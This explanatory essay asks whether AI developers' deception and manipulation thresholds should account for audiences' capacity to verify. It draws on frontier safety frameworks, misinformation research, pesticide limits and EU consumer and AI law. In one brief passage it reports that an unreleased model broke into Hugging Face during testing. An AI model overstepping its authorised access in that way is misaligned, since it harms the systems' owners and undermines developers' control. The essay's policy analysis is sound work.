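# Should AI misuse risk thresholds depend on the audience's capacity to verify?

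## What a misuse threshold is and where the audience enters it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that set misuse thresholds. A misuse threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model because people could use it to do harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Most of the thresholds concern weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. A few concern deception, including scams, impersonation and propaganda. The harm from deception depends partly on the audience, the people who receive the system's output, because some of them can check what they are told and some cannot. People disagree about whether developers should consider this difference when they set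 thresholds.

For example, a fraudster could give an AI system a recording of a woman speaking and have it call her father, in her voice, to say that she is under arrest and needs money within the hour. One father hangs up and dials his daughter's own number. She answers from her desk, and he has lost two minutes. Another father gets the same call while his daughter is at sea with no signal. He has no one else to ask, and his bank's fraud line operates in a language he barely speaks, so he pays. The model, the fraudster's instructions and the sound of the voice are the same in both cases, so testing the voice system alone would not show a developer the difference.

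### Thresholds, safeguards and what is left over

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Such thresholds can be quite exact. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets one hacking threshold at a 50% success rate on offensive security problems that would take a median human expert eight hours.

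A risk threshold is an amount of expected harm in the world. Developers seldom state one as a number. OpenAI comes close in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

Developers rely on capability because they can measure it before release. Expected harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model, whom they would target and how those targets would respond, so the audience is one of the factors a capability test leaves out. For weapons, capability can be separated from the audience well enough, since a developer can score a model on virology questions without involving any victims. But scoring a model's persuasiveness requires recruited or simulated listeners, and the score measures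 the model's effect on those listeners. A developer who tests deception on English-speaking adults from an online panel has therefore chosen an audience, even if the company's policy doesn't mention one.

A recent case shows what happens at a threshold. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. The company tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first Critical one the company had given any model. The practice of pairing capability levels with required protections goes back to Anthropic's policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that first version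 also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

Those protections are the safeguards, which are measures that reduce misuse of a given model, such as refusals, monitoring, identity checks and labels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) groups the safeguards against malicious users by the claim about the user that a developer would have to defend. The developer might claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists attempts to trick it into complying. The developer might also claim that monitors catch these users before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access.

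Developers decide whether to release a model based on its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind lists considerations for judging this risk: how well the safeguards work, the likelihood and consequences of misuse, the scope of the deployment, what other public models already offer, and the record of past incidents. The company could consider the audience under "consequences", but its example of scope, which contrasts small private releases with large public ones, covers only how many people have access to the model, not whom they might deceive.

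Developers also care about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what would happen without it. The estimate depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, while for its biological threshold OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021. Both then allow for rival models when they decide how strong the safeguards must be. Con artists impersonated relatives by telephone long before voice cloning, so a marginal-risk test of the call to the two fathers would count only the extra money the cloned voice brings in.

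### The deceived person is sometimes the user and sometimes not

The user, meaning the person who operates the AI system, is sometimes also the audience. For example, a man asks a chatbot whether an investment is sound and it misleads him, perhaps by mistake or because the business that set it up instructed it to. The model's developer has the conversation on its servers. The developer may also know the man's language and approximate age, and can change the answer, add a source or tell him where to check.

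In the cloned-voice case, the audience is a third party. The developer sees the fraudster's account and request but never encounters the father, so it has to infer what it can about him from the request (a script "for a pensioner", an unusual language) or from general statistics about whom fraudsters target. Refusing requests, monitoring use and checking identity are all directed at the fraudster. Only labels and other marks of origin reach the father with the content, and they help him only if his phone displays them and he understands them.

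Real cases can blur this distinction. A fraudster can set up a chatbot to correspond with his victims, so that they talk to the model while he holds the account. Or an honest user can believe a false answer and forward it to forty relatives, who receive it from someone they trust. The distinction still helps show whom a remedy would protect. A rule that chatbots must take extra care with users who cannot check their answers would help the investor but not the father, because he isn't a user.

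### Why checking matters for deception and hardly at all for weapons

Someone who releases a pathogen does not need the victims to believe anything. How badly a disease harms people varies greatly with age, general health and distance from a hospital, but being good at spotting falsehoods does not make anyone immune. With weapons, the ability to verify matters only in marginal cases, when an attacker pretends to have a weapon or when people must decide whether to trust an official warning.

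Hacking lies in between, because some attacks depend on what people believe and others don't. A forged message from the boss works only if someone in the office is taken in, whereas an attack through a software flaw succeeds or fails whatever the owner believes. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists successful "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving access, among the steps a model might have to carry out in a long attack.

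Scams and propaganda campaigns work by making people believe something false, so they have very little effect if nobody believes the message. This is why capacity to verify is of interest. It means how well a person can find out whether a message is true and its source real, given the skills, time, tools and institutions available to them.

The father on the telephone needs skill, which here means knowing that software can copy a voice and that he can check by ringing back on a number he already has. He also needs time, which the fraudster's one-hour deadline is meant to deny him. The tools he needs may be no more than a second telephone and enough credit to use it. He needs institutions that answer when he calls, such as a bank, a police station or (for a political rumour) a newsroom that has looked into the story, and he has to trust them enough to call. All of this has to exist in a language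 he understands. In a low-resource language, one with little text or few tools available for training and checking AI systems, a careful reader may search for a correction that nobody has written.

Strength in one of these ingredients does not make up for the lack of another. A retired judge with an hour to spare but no one to call cannot verify a claim, and neither can a well-connected teenager who has never heard of voice cloning. Some ingredients also depend more on the moment than on the person, since the same person checks better at noon than at three in the morning. A developer can observe almost none of this directly and has to rely on proxies such as age, country and language. How good those proxies are is an empirical question.

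Capacity is distinct from susceptibility and discernment. Susceptibility is the probability that a person exposed to a deceptive message believes it or acts on it. Discernment is the ability to tell true items from false ones, as distinct from a tendency to believe or doubt everything. A father who hangs up on every caller has very low susceptibility but no discernment, so he will also hang up on his daughter when she really is under arrest. A measure that only makes people more suspicious can therefore reduce fraud and still leave them worse off.

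### The risk sum

The harm a model adds through deception can be written as a sum over groups of people:

**H = Σ (n × Δp × L)**

Here *n* is the number of people in a group whom the deception reaches, *Δp* is how much the model adds to the probability that one of them is deceived, and *L* is the average loss per successful deception. The total is the product of these three for each group, summed over all groups.

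The audience's capacity to verify mainly affects *Δp*. It also affects *L*, because someone who discovers the fraud within the hour may get their bank to stop the transfer. It affects *n* because fraudsters choose their targets and will call a group more if its members pay more often.

A developer who measures marginal risk, using *Δp* rather than *p*, is looking for the group that AI harms most, which need not be the group in the worst position overall. People with very little capacity to verify may already fall for crude, human-made scams. If so, a better scam raises their probability of being deceived only a little, and the largest rise may occur among people whose checks used to work, such as those who recognised fraud by its bad grammar or trusted their ear for a familiar voice.

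Two candidate rules follow from the sum. An average rule compares the threshold with the mean added harm per person, which is *H* divided by the size of the whole population. A most-exposed-group rule calculates the added harm per member of each group and compares the threshold with the largest result. The population average can never exceed the largest group average, so if both rules use the same threshold, the most-exposed-group rule always triggers at least as early. The two figures are equal only when every group suffers the same added harm per member. The most-exposed-group rule also needs a list of groups fixed in advance. Otherwise, the population can always be divided finely enough to find a tiny group, or eventually a single unlucky person, whose loss exceeds any threshold.

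An average rule differs from a test on an average person. Among people the deception reaches, the correct average is the mean of *Δp × L*, which equals the mean of *Δp* times the mean of *L*, plus the covariance between them. The covariance is positive when the people whose risk rises most also tend to lose most. A developer who measures how far a model deceives a typical listener and multiplies by a typical loss leaves it out. If the same people are easier to deceive, have more to lose and receive more of the calls, this shortcut understates the total harm. So one can object to testing on an average audience without holding any view about fairness between groups.

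The sum treats each deception as a separate event with a measurable loss. This suits fraud much better than propaganda, where the harm may be a lost election or a general collapse of trust, and where one person's false belief makes the next person's more likely.

### What developers specify about attackers and targets

Developers describe the attacker with some care in their thresholds for weapons. Google DeepMind defines its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by the help a model gives to "low to medium resourced actors". OpenAI defines its middle tier for biological and chemical threats by meaningful help to "novice actors", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and a higher tier partly by help to experts. Neither company describes the victims, and given what was said above about pathogens, neither has an obvious reason to.

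Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and linked the update to its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version keeps the level but marks it as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company does not specify whose beliefs and behaviour it means, and a context such as an election or a medical decision includes both people who can check what they are told and people who cannot.

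The same definition also requires the change in belief to come about "over the course of interactions with the model". This covers a chatbot that influences the person it talks to, including one that a fraudster uses on victims, but it fits poorly with a forged document or a thousand articles under false names, where the audience never interacts with a model. Google DeepMind does assume something about what audiences can do for themselves, since it cites the viability of "social defenses" among its reasons for recommending only moderately strict security for the weights of a model that meets the definition.

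OpenAI used to have a persuasion threshold that referred to the people being persuaded. Under the first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, a model was Critical for persuasion if its content could convince "almost anyone" to act against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns persuasion risks to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI states that persuasion does not meet these criteria.

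It does not say which criterion persuasion fails, but the bar for severity alone would exclude most fraud. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A scam that takes $1,000 from each victim would have to succeed 100 million times to do $100 billion of damage. Measurability is another obstacle. Fortune (2025) quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service and added that the risk is hard to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that fights manipulated media, told the magazine that the downgrade was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, conceded that persuasion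 needs a response from society as a whole but denied that this relieves a developer of responsibility. That seems right, since the need for others to act is no reason for a developer not to measure its own contribution, although the difficulty of measuring it may be.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers manipulation again, because the law requires OpenAI to address it. OpenAI defines the risk by examples such as influence operations and election interference. It sets tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, which it prefers to monitor after release rather than test for beforehand. Ordinary fraud is not among the examples, and it is unclear whether a million scams of $1,000 each would count as the "single incident" that reaches $1 billion. The cloned-voice call probably falls outside the framework, and OpenAI would have to deal with it under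 its ordinary usage rules.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It decided to do so because of Astra's results on hacking tests and because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. When OpenAI rated Astra two weeks after the announcement, it still pointed readers to the April 2025 framework.

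European rules put more pressure on developers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, which separately bans certain systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The Code's stated aims, reproduced in Zacherl's reader's edition, include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 as requiring signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, and to explain how those thresholds guide their decisions. These are risk thresholds, the kind that can most easily take an audience into account, and on this summary the developer chooses what goes into them. METR, whose template draws mainly on the Code, defines harmful manipulation as the distortion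 of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This definition identifies its audience by size and power, so it covers a head of government but not a lone pensioner who cannot ring anyone back to check, unless a great many people like him are targeted.

Anthropic addresses misuse risks in two documents. The first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary and has been at version 3.4 since July 8. The policy's public revision history up to May (Anthropic, 2026) records changes to the thresholds for weapons and AI research but mentions none for manipulation. A 2025 entry describes the attacker as a moderately resourced state program. Anthropic addresses manipulation in the second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy California's law on frontier AI. The framework describes a tiered system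 for evaluating models against each risk it covers.

| Threshold or definition | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, weapons | low to medium resources | no description |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | no description | no description |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | no description | "high stakes contexts" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, tier 2 | novices with basic training | no description |
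| OpenAI, hacking, tier 2 | small organizations | "reasonably hardened targets" |
| thezvi, quoting OpenAI's persuasion level of 2023 | no description | "almost anyone" |
| METR, manipulation (definition only) | no description | large populations, powerful individuals |
| Anthropic, weapons threshold of 2025 | moderately resourced states | no description |

Developers' weapons thresholds specify the attacker's skill but not the target's, and this omission is harmless. For hacking, OpenAI describes both sides. Its middle tier requires a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and its top tier requires one that defeats hardened critical systems. OpenAI therefore already writes thresholds relative to a defence when the defence is a computer's. The manipulation thresholds leave out the attacker, and these companies and METR describe the target only by a context,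 a head count or a rank. None of the wordings in the table describes how well the target can check what it is told.

When thresholds do take a target's defences into account, they assume strong ones. A hardened network is difficult to break into, and "almost anyone" includes people who are sceptical or well advised. A threshold of this form is reached only when good defences fail, and a model may do a great deal of damage to people with poor defences before then. A developer who bases a deception threshold on the hacking pattern has to decide whether the target is the father who could ring his daughter or the father who could not, because the threshold would fall in a different place for each.

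## The case for one threshold for every audience

Developers who set a threshold for deception set the same one for everybody. This is common practice more than a defended position, since developers leave the audience's capacity to verify out of the frameworks described above without defending the omission. A case for the practice has to draw on people who were mostly writing about other subjects, such as foreign interference or companies that loosen their own rules. Of the four arguments below, only the claim that online misinformation does less harm than people fear has a large literature behind it, and the researchers who make it don't apply it to thresholds.

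A single threshold can still take account of the audience's capacity to verify. A developer could set one threshold for the whole world, low enough to protect the people who are worst at checking. Current practice is to set a single threshold without considering who can check. The arguments support having one threshold much better than they support ignoring the audience's capacity to verify.

### Content that crosses borders

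Suppose a developer decides that people in one country are good at checking whether messages are genuine, and releases a stronger voice model there than in a neighbouring country where people are bad at it. A fraudster in the first country can use the stronger model to telephone people in the second. Wherever content travels freely, the most lenient threshold determines the risk everyone faces. Releasing a model's weights (its parameters) makes the problem worse, because the developer then has no control over who uses the model or on whom.

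Language barriers used to limit some foreign disinformation. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, a paper listed by Stanford Law School, gives the example of intelligence officials who want to interfere in a foreign election but have too few staff who know the language. Generative AI lets them write targeted disinformation cheaply in the voters' native language. According to the fact-checking site SEE Check, researchers have already documented state-backed campaigns, including Russian ones, that use AI to translate their narratives.

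So separate thresholds for separate countries would not stop content made in one country from reaching people in another. But a developer still has to decide where to put the single threshold. If content made anywhere can reach the father who has no one to call, he is part of the audience for every release, and the threshold has to be low enough to protect him. People who check well would then wait longer for a model they could have coped with. That is a real drawback, but the fact that content crosses borders is no reason to make the father bear the risk instead.

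False content also spreads much less beyond its intended audience when that audience is the user. For example, the false answer given to the man who asked a chatbot about an investment mostly stays with him, and the developer usually knows roughly where he is.

### A standard that outsiders can check

A shared test lets people compare models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) evaluated the persuasiveness of seven leading models from Anthropic and its competitors in two survey experiments with 19,145 respondents. If each company had picked its own audience and corrected for that audience's scepticism, nobody could have compared the results.

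Correcting for the audience also lets a developer argue for a lower score. Suppose the threshold is a 3-percentage-point increase in the probability of being deceived, and a model scores 4 on the test panel. The developer claims that its real audience is warier than the panel, takes 30% off the score to get 2.8, and releases the model. An auditor can repeat the test, but can't check the claim about the real audience without data that perhaps only the developer has.

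The worry about discretion has some basis. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), in Fortune, noted OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. Neither the statement nor her comment concerns audiences, but an audience correction would be one more thing a company could adjust.

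These objections apply to corrections that a developer makes after seeing the result, not to choosing several groups in advance, publishing the list and testing every model on all of them. That would keep the models comparable and add information. A regulator could also allow audience corrections only when they raise the estimate of harm. The developer would then gain nothing by claiming that its audience is unusually wary, although it would still care a good deal about which groups were on the list.

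### Who the generic audience is

A single test for every audience still needs participants, and the usual ones are far from representative of every audience. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and measure whether their views shift. Probably the largest public experiment, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, had more than 42,000 participants, all from the UK. Another ran in the United States, Canada and Poland.

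The typical participant, then, lives in a fairly wealthy democracy, speaks English and has agreed to talk to a chatbot for money. Such a sample probably underrepresents people who are ill, rarely go online or distrust strangers offering payment. Some of these people are harder to deceive than the participants, and some are much easier.

According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, experiments in Canada and Poland gave results like the American ones. The Polish result is encouraging for defenders of a common test because Poland differs in language. Together, the results are decent evidence that an average effect found in one such country will hold in another. We can infer little from them about countries with weak newspapers and no working fraud line, or about how widely people within each country differ.

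Research on misinformation has the same slant. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) searched for scholarly articles that mention both social media and the name of a country, for the 91 countries with at least 10 million people. The European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia dominated the results compared with countries of similar population. The researchers warn against treating Western countries as the default and think it plausible that social media does more harm elsewhere.

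Another difficulty is that the experiments measure changes in attitude, which can happen without deception. The AISI study found that attitudes on political questions moved by about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A participant who comes to favour a policy after a chat may have been given good reasons, and her score doesn't show whether she would ring her daughter to check before paying a caller. A threshold based on such scores would make models easy to compare but would reveal little about scams.

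### Treating people alike

A uniform threshold means developers don't have to rank audiences by competence. A developer that tightened its rules for pensioners or people who left school early would have to say that it considers them easier to fool. Many of them would resent that, some with good reason.

The people who draw up such a ranking are also likely to get it wrong. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes the "third-person effect", the well-documented tendency to think that propaganda and misinformation influence other people more than oneself. It also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news on average, and that their more common mistake was to doubt true news. A company that relies on its staff's intuitions will probably overestimate how gullible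 foreigners or old people are.

This is a good reason not to guess an audience's capacity to verify, but measuring it would answer the objection as well as saying nothing about it. The 40-country result is also an average, so some groups could do far worse.

A judgement about people's capacity to verify can be about their circumstances rather than their competence. If a bank runs its fraud line in a language that a customer barely speaks, a developer who notes this is criticising the bank, not the customer. Defining a group by circumstances, such as having no fraud line or no newsroom that covers local rumours, implies nothing about its members' intelligence. Defining a group by age or schooling comes closer to ranking people by competence, and the moral objection to that remains even when the measurements are sound.

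An average rule treats people equally in one respect, because a dollar lost counts the same whoever loses it. But this is true only if the developer counts everyone's losses. A developer that tests on a panel counts only the losses of people who resemble the panel, so someone who cares about equal treatment should object to current practice as well.

### Whether the average harm is small

The remaining argument is that online misinformation does too little harm, on average, to justify adjusting the threshold for each audience. Budak and colleagues reviewed research on how much false and extremist content people see. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Fake news sites made up 0.1% of the media Americans consumed, including television. Large numbers often mislead because reporters leave out the total. Posts by Russian trolls reached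 as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

One percent of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election, and less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Many of these heavy consumers seek out this material. On YouTube, only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, whose viewers often subscribe to them or arrive through links on other sites.

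Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that generative AI need not change this picture much. They took three fears in turn:

- **Quantity.** AI can produce more misinformation, but people who want it can already find plenty, and nobody has more attention to give.
- **Quality.** Photoshop could make false images convincing long ago, and most people see little false content of any quality. AI also helps honest journalists. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much to tip the balance.
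- **Personalisation.** Reaching people costs more than writing to them, and AI does not make it cheaper. Political messages aimed at particular types of people have had small effects.

Events since then have partly supported them. Simon and Altay concluded that AI affected the 2024 elections less than many had predicted, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered more. They cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) still expect AI's effects to fall short of the fears, though they expect larger effects where AI helps actors with few resources and where states control the technology. AISI has also said that concerns about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", while warning that models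 are becoming more persuasive.

Other parts of the 2023 argument look weaker now. Its authors set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots could befriend people and then feed them falsehoods. By September 2026 Simon accepted that conversation with a chatbot can change minds, and more cheaply than a traditional campaign can. He now bases his scepticism on the difficulty of getting people to talk to a chatbot in the first place.

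Critics dispute the low averages themselves. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue that misinformation is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour. Definitions matter because most exposure studies rely on lists of untrustworthy websites, which miss misleading claims on any other site. Sander van der Linden, one of the critics, told Undark (*Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, 2024) that nobody can yet add up what a person sees across all platforms, let alone what they hear from neighbours and on television.

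Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, answered that people who already distrust institutions seek out misinformation, so the distrust explains both the belief and the behaviour. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, replied that the influence runs both ways. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites two meta-analyses that found small effects of conspiracy beliefs on behaviour. It also cites a study of 166 countries in which a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a drop of two percentage points in vaccination. This is only a correlation, but a drop of that size would mean many more unvaccinated children.

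Even if the low averages are right, they don't justify ignoring the audience, because a small average can hide great harm in a small group. If 1% of users account for 80% of exposures, their average exposure is 80 times that of the whole population and about 400 times that of the other 99%. If harm is proportional to exposure, then when average harm across the population reaches a threshold, average harm in that 1% is 80 times the threshold. Budak and colleagues themselves want platforms and researchers to measure the extremes, "where consumption is highest and the risk of real-world harm is greatest".

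Audiences therefore differ greatly in how much exposure is concentrated among them, but this isn't mainly a difference in capacity to verify. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that heavy consumers have access to good information and reject it. Many of them may already believe what a new fake article claims, in which case AI adds little to the risk they face themselves, whatever they go on to do to other people. For propaganda, the most exposed group may not be the one least able to check.

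The argument from low demand fails for fraud because victims don't have to seek it out. A fraudster posing as a man's daughter gets his attention just by calling him. Simon, Altay and Mercier never claimed that the argument covered fraud, and they list scams and identity theft among the problems that alarm about misinformation might overshadow.

The remaining argument for one threshold is that separate thresholds require more testing. The anonymous researcher who told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release also called it more amorphous than the risks from weapons or hacking. Dividing the audience makes evaluation harder still, because it leaves fewer participants in each group. The AISI study had 42,000 participants and 19 models, or about 2,200 people per model if spread evenly. Ten groups would leave about 220 people in each, before setting any aside as a control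 group, while three groups would leave over 700. So a developer could test a few groups but not many. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told the same reporters that persuasion may be gravely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. An experiment on paid adults in democracies would include no children and nobody living in an authoritarian state.

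## The case for a threshold set by the most exposed group

People who favour setting the threshold by the most exposed group want developers to test models on groups such as children, or people with no one to call to check a claim, and to judge each model by its worst result. If a model is acceptable for most people but seriously harmful to an identifiable group, they would count it as a failure and require the developer to add safeguards or withhold it.

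The moral argument is that the people who gain from a model are often not the people it harms. The father who pays the fraudster doesn't benefit when thousands of other people use the same model to narrate audiobooks. He never agreed to the risk, since he isn't a user, and losing his savings is worse than waiting a few months for a better narrator. People who add up gains and losses will answer that enough small delays can outweigh a few pensioners losing their savings. Philosophers have not settled that disagreement, but regulators in several older fields have had to choose, and they have often protected people in the father's position.

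### Chemicals and radiation

The US Environmental Protection Agency sets reference doses for chemicals. Its *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet* (2023), on a group of industrial chemicals, defines a reference dose as an estimate of how much people can swallow every day of their lives without appreciable risk. The estimate must cover the whole population, "including sensitive subgroups".

Toxicologists usually start from the highest dose that did no harm in a study. If every dose did some harm, they can start from the lowest one or fit a curve to the results. They then divide the starting dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the study leaves unknown. In 1986 the EPA did this for the insecticide chlorpyrifos, using a human study. The starting dose was 0.03 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The agency divided it by 10, because some people are more sensitive than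 others, and arrived at 0.003. A 15-kilogram child could therefore take in 0.045 milligrams a day.

For pesticides in food, the EPA explains, the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 directs it to add another factor of ten when it assesses the risk to infants and children. Applying the full factor to the 1986 figure would lower the dose to 0.0003 and the child's daily amount to 0.0045 milligrams, a hundredth of the amount based on the study alone. The agency may use a different factor only if reliable data show that the result would be safe for children. So the larger margin stays in place when data are missing, and anyone who wants a smaller one has to supply the evidence.

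The EPA can use this method without knowing who the sensitive people are. A table in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered* splits the general factor of ten into two factors of about 3 (the square root of 10). One allows for differences in how people's bodies take up and dispose of a chemical, and the other for differences in how strongly they react to it. The two factors are equal by default, which suggests they are more a rule of thumb than a measurement.

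The resulting limit applies to everyone because children and adults eat apples from the same crop. A most-exposed-group rule for AI could likewise set one low threshold for every audience, which would keep the advantages of a uniform threshold.

Radiation protection allows for people who receive a larger dose, whereas the EPA's factor protects people whom a given dose harms more. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many countries follow, tells regulators to estimate the dose to a "representative person", someone whose dose is typical of the more highly exposed members of the public. Near a nuclear plant, this might be a person who lives by the fence and eats local fish. A deception threshold would need to allow for both kinds of variation, because fraudsters call some people more often and some people are worse at checking.

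### Consumer law

Consumer law is a closer precedent because it deals with deception itself. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Article 5 makes two exceptions. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the court considers its effect on the average member of that group. The court does the same if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", provided that the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

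The exception for foreseeable harm matters more for AI because it applies even if the trader targeted no one. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, explains that the trader's intention is irrelevant and that a practice can be unfair even if it would not deceive the average consumer. Similarly, a developer who releases a voice model does not target pensioners but could easily foresee that fraudsters will use it to target them.

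Poor education and language barriers are harder to fit into the directive's list of grounds. Ondrejová reads the list as closed, so unemployment or money trouble does not count by itself, while the European Commission's guidance treats it as "indicative only". Even on her strict reading, "infirmity" is broad enough to cover people with little schooling, people who don't know the relevant language, foreigners and people without internet access. For language, she cites a 1989 EU Court of Justice ruling on the sale of language courses and teaching materials. By her account, the court was worried about customers who had fallen behind in their education, so the ruling is better support for counting education than for counting language.

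The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar rule. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the agency asks whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. When a seller targets a specific audience, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the agency asks whether the practice is likely to mislead a reasonable member of that audience. A dying patient may reasonably believe a promise of a cure that a healthy person would dismiss. When the FTC evaluates advertising to children, it also allows for their limited ability to detect exaggeration and untruth.

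The American rule also loosens the standard for skilled audiences. The FTC judges an advertisement for prescription drugs by what doctors know, so a seller may tell doctors things that would mislead their patients. A threshold set by the most exposed group never loosens because an audience is skilled.

The 1983 statement also considers people's capacity to verify, though it doesn't use that term. The FTC asks whether people could have found the missing information elsewhere and how familiar they are with the product. It is slower to act when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants customers to return has little reason to lie to them. A caller who claims to be holding someone's daughter wants a single payment, so he doesn't need repeat business, and his victim can't easily check the claim.

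Both laws, however, apply to a seller who chooses a message and sends it to customers. A model developer is further from the victim, more like a telephone manufacturer. The consumer-law precedents therefore establish that misleading one group can be enough to make a practice wrongful, but not that the maker of a general tool is responsible when someone uses it to mislead. Pesticide law does set limits on a product in advance, regardless of who eats it. The case for a threshold set by the most exposed group has to combine the consumer-law and pesticide precedents, because no single precedent supports all of it.

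### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act addresses this concern by prohibiting anyone from selling or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts behaviour, or has that objective, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, give the example of AI scams that take advantage of older people's reduced cognitive capacity.

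In the same guidelines, the Commission comes close to arguing explicitly for a threshold set by the most exposed group. It writes that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children and the other groups the article protects, and it recommends precaution when the evidence is uncertain.

Low literacy alone does not bring someone under the article. The Commission excludes vulnerable groups "other than those defined by age, disability or specific socio-economic situation". It mentions low digital literacy only as something that often accompanies old age or poverty and makes exploitation harder to notice. A poor man who reads badly is therefore covered because he is poor, while a man who reads equally badly but has a steady income is probably not covered unless a disability explains his difficulty.

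The Commission doesn't discuss language as a vulnerability under this article, so language can count only through another status. The Commission does include migrants, refugees and ethnic minorities, many of whom have to deal with banks and police in a language they speak poorly. But someone who has always lived in the same region, and whose language has few speakers and no fact-checkers, would have to show that he belongs to an ethnic minority or qualifies in some other way.

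The Commission gives circumstances even less weight. It excludes loneliness because anybody may experience it, which seems to exclude having a daughter at sea with no signal too. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, may still protect lonely people. That ban covers everyone, but it requires proof that the technique appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) does not require this proof because the Commission assumes that the protected groups are already less able to defend themselves.

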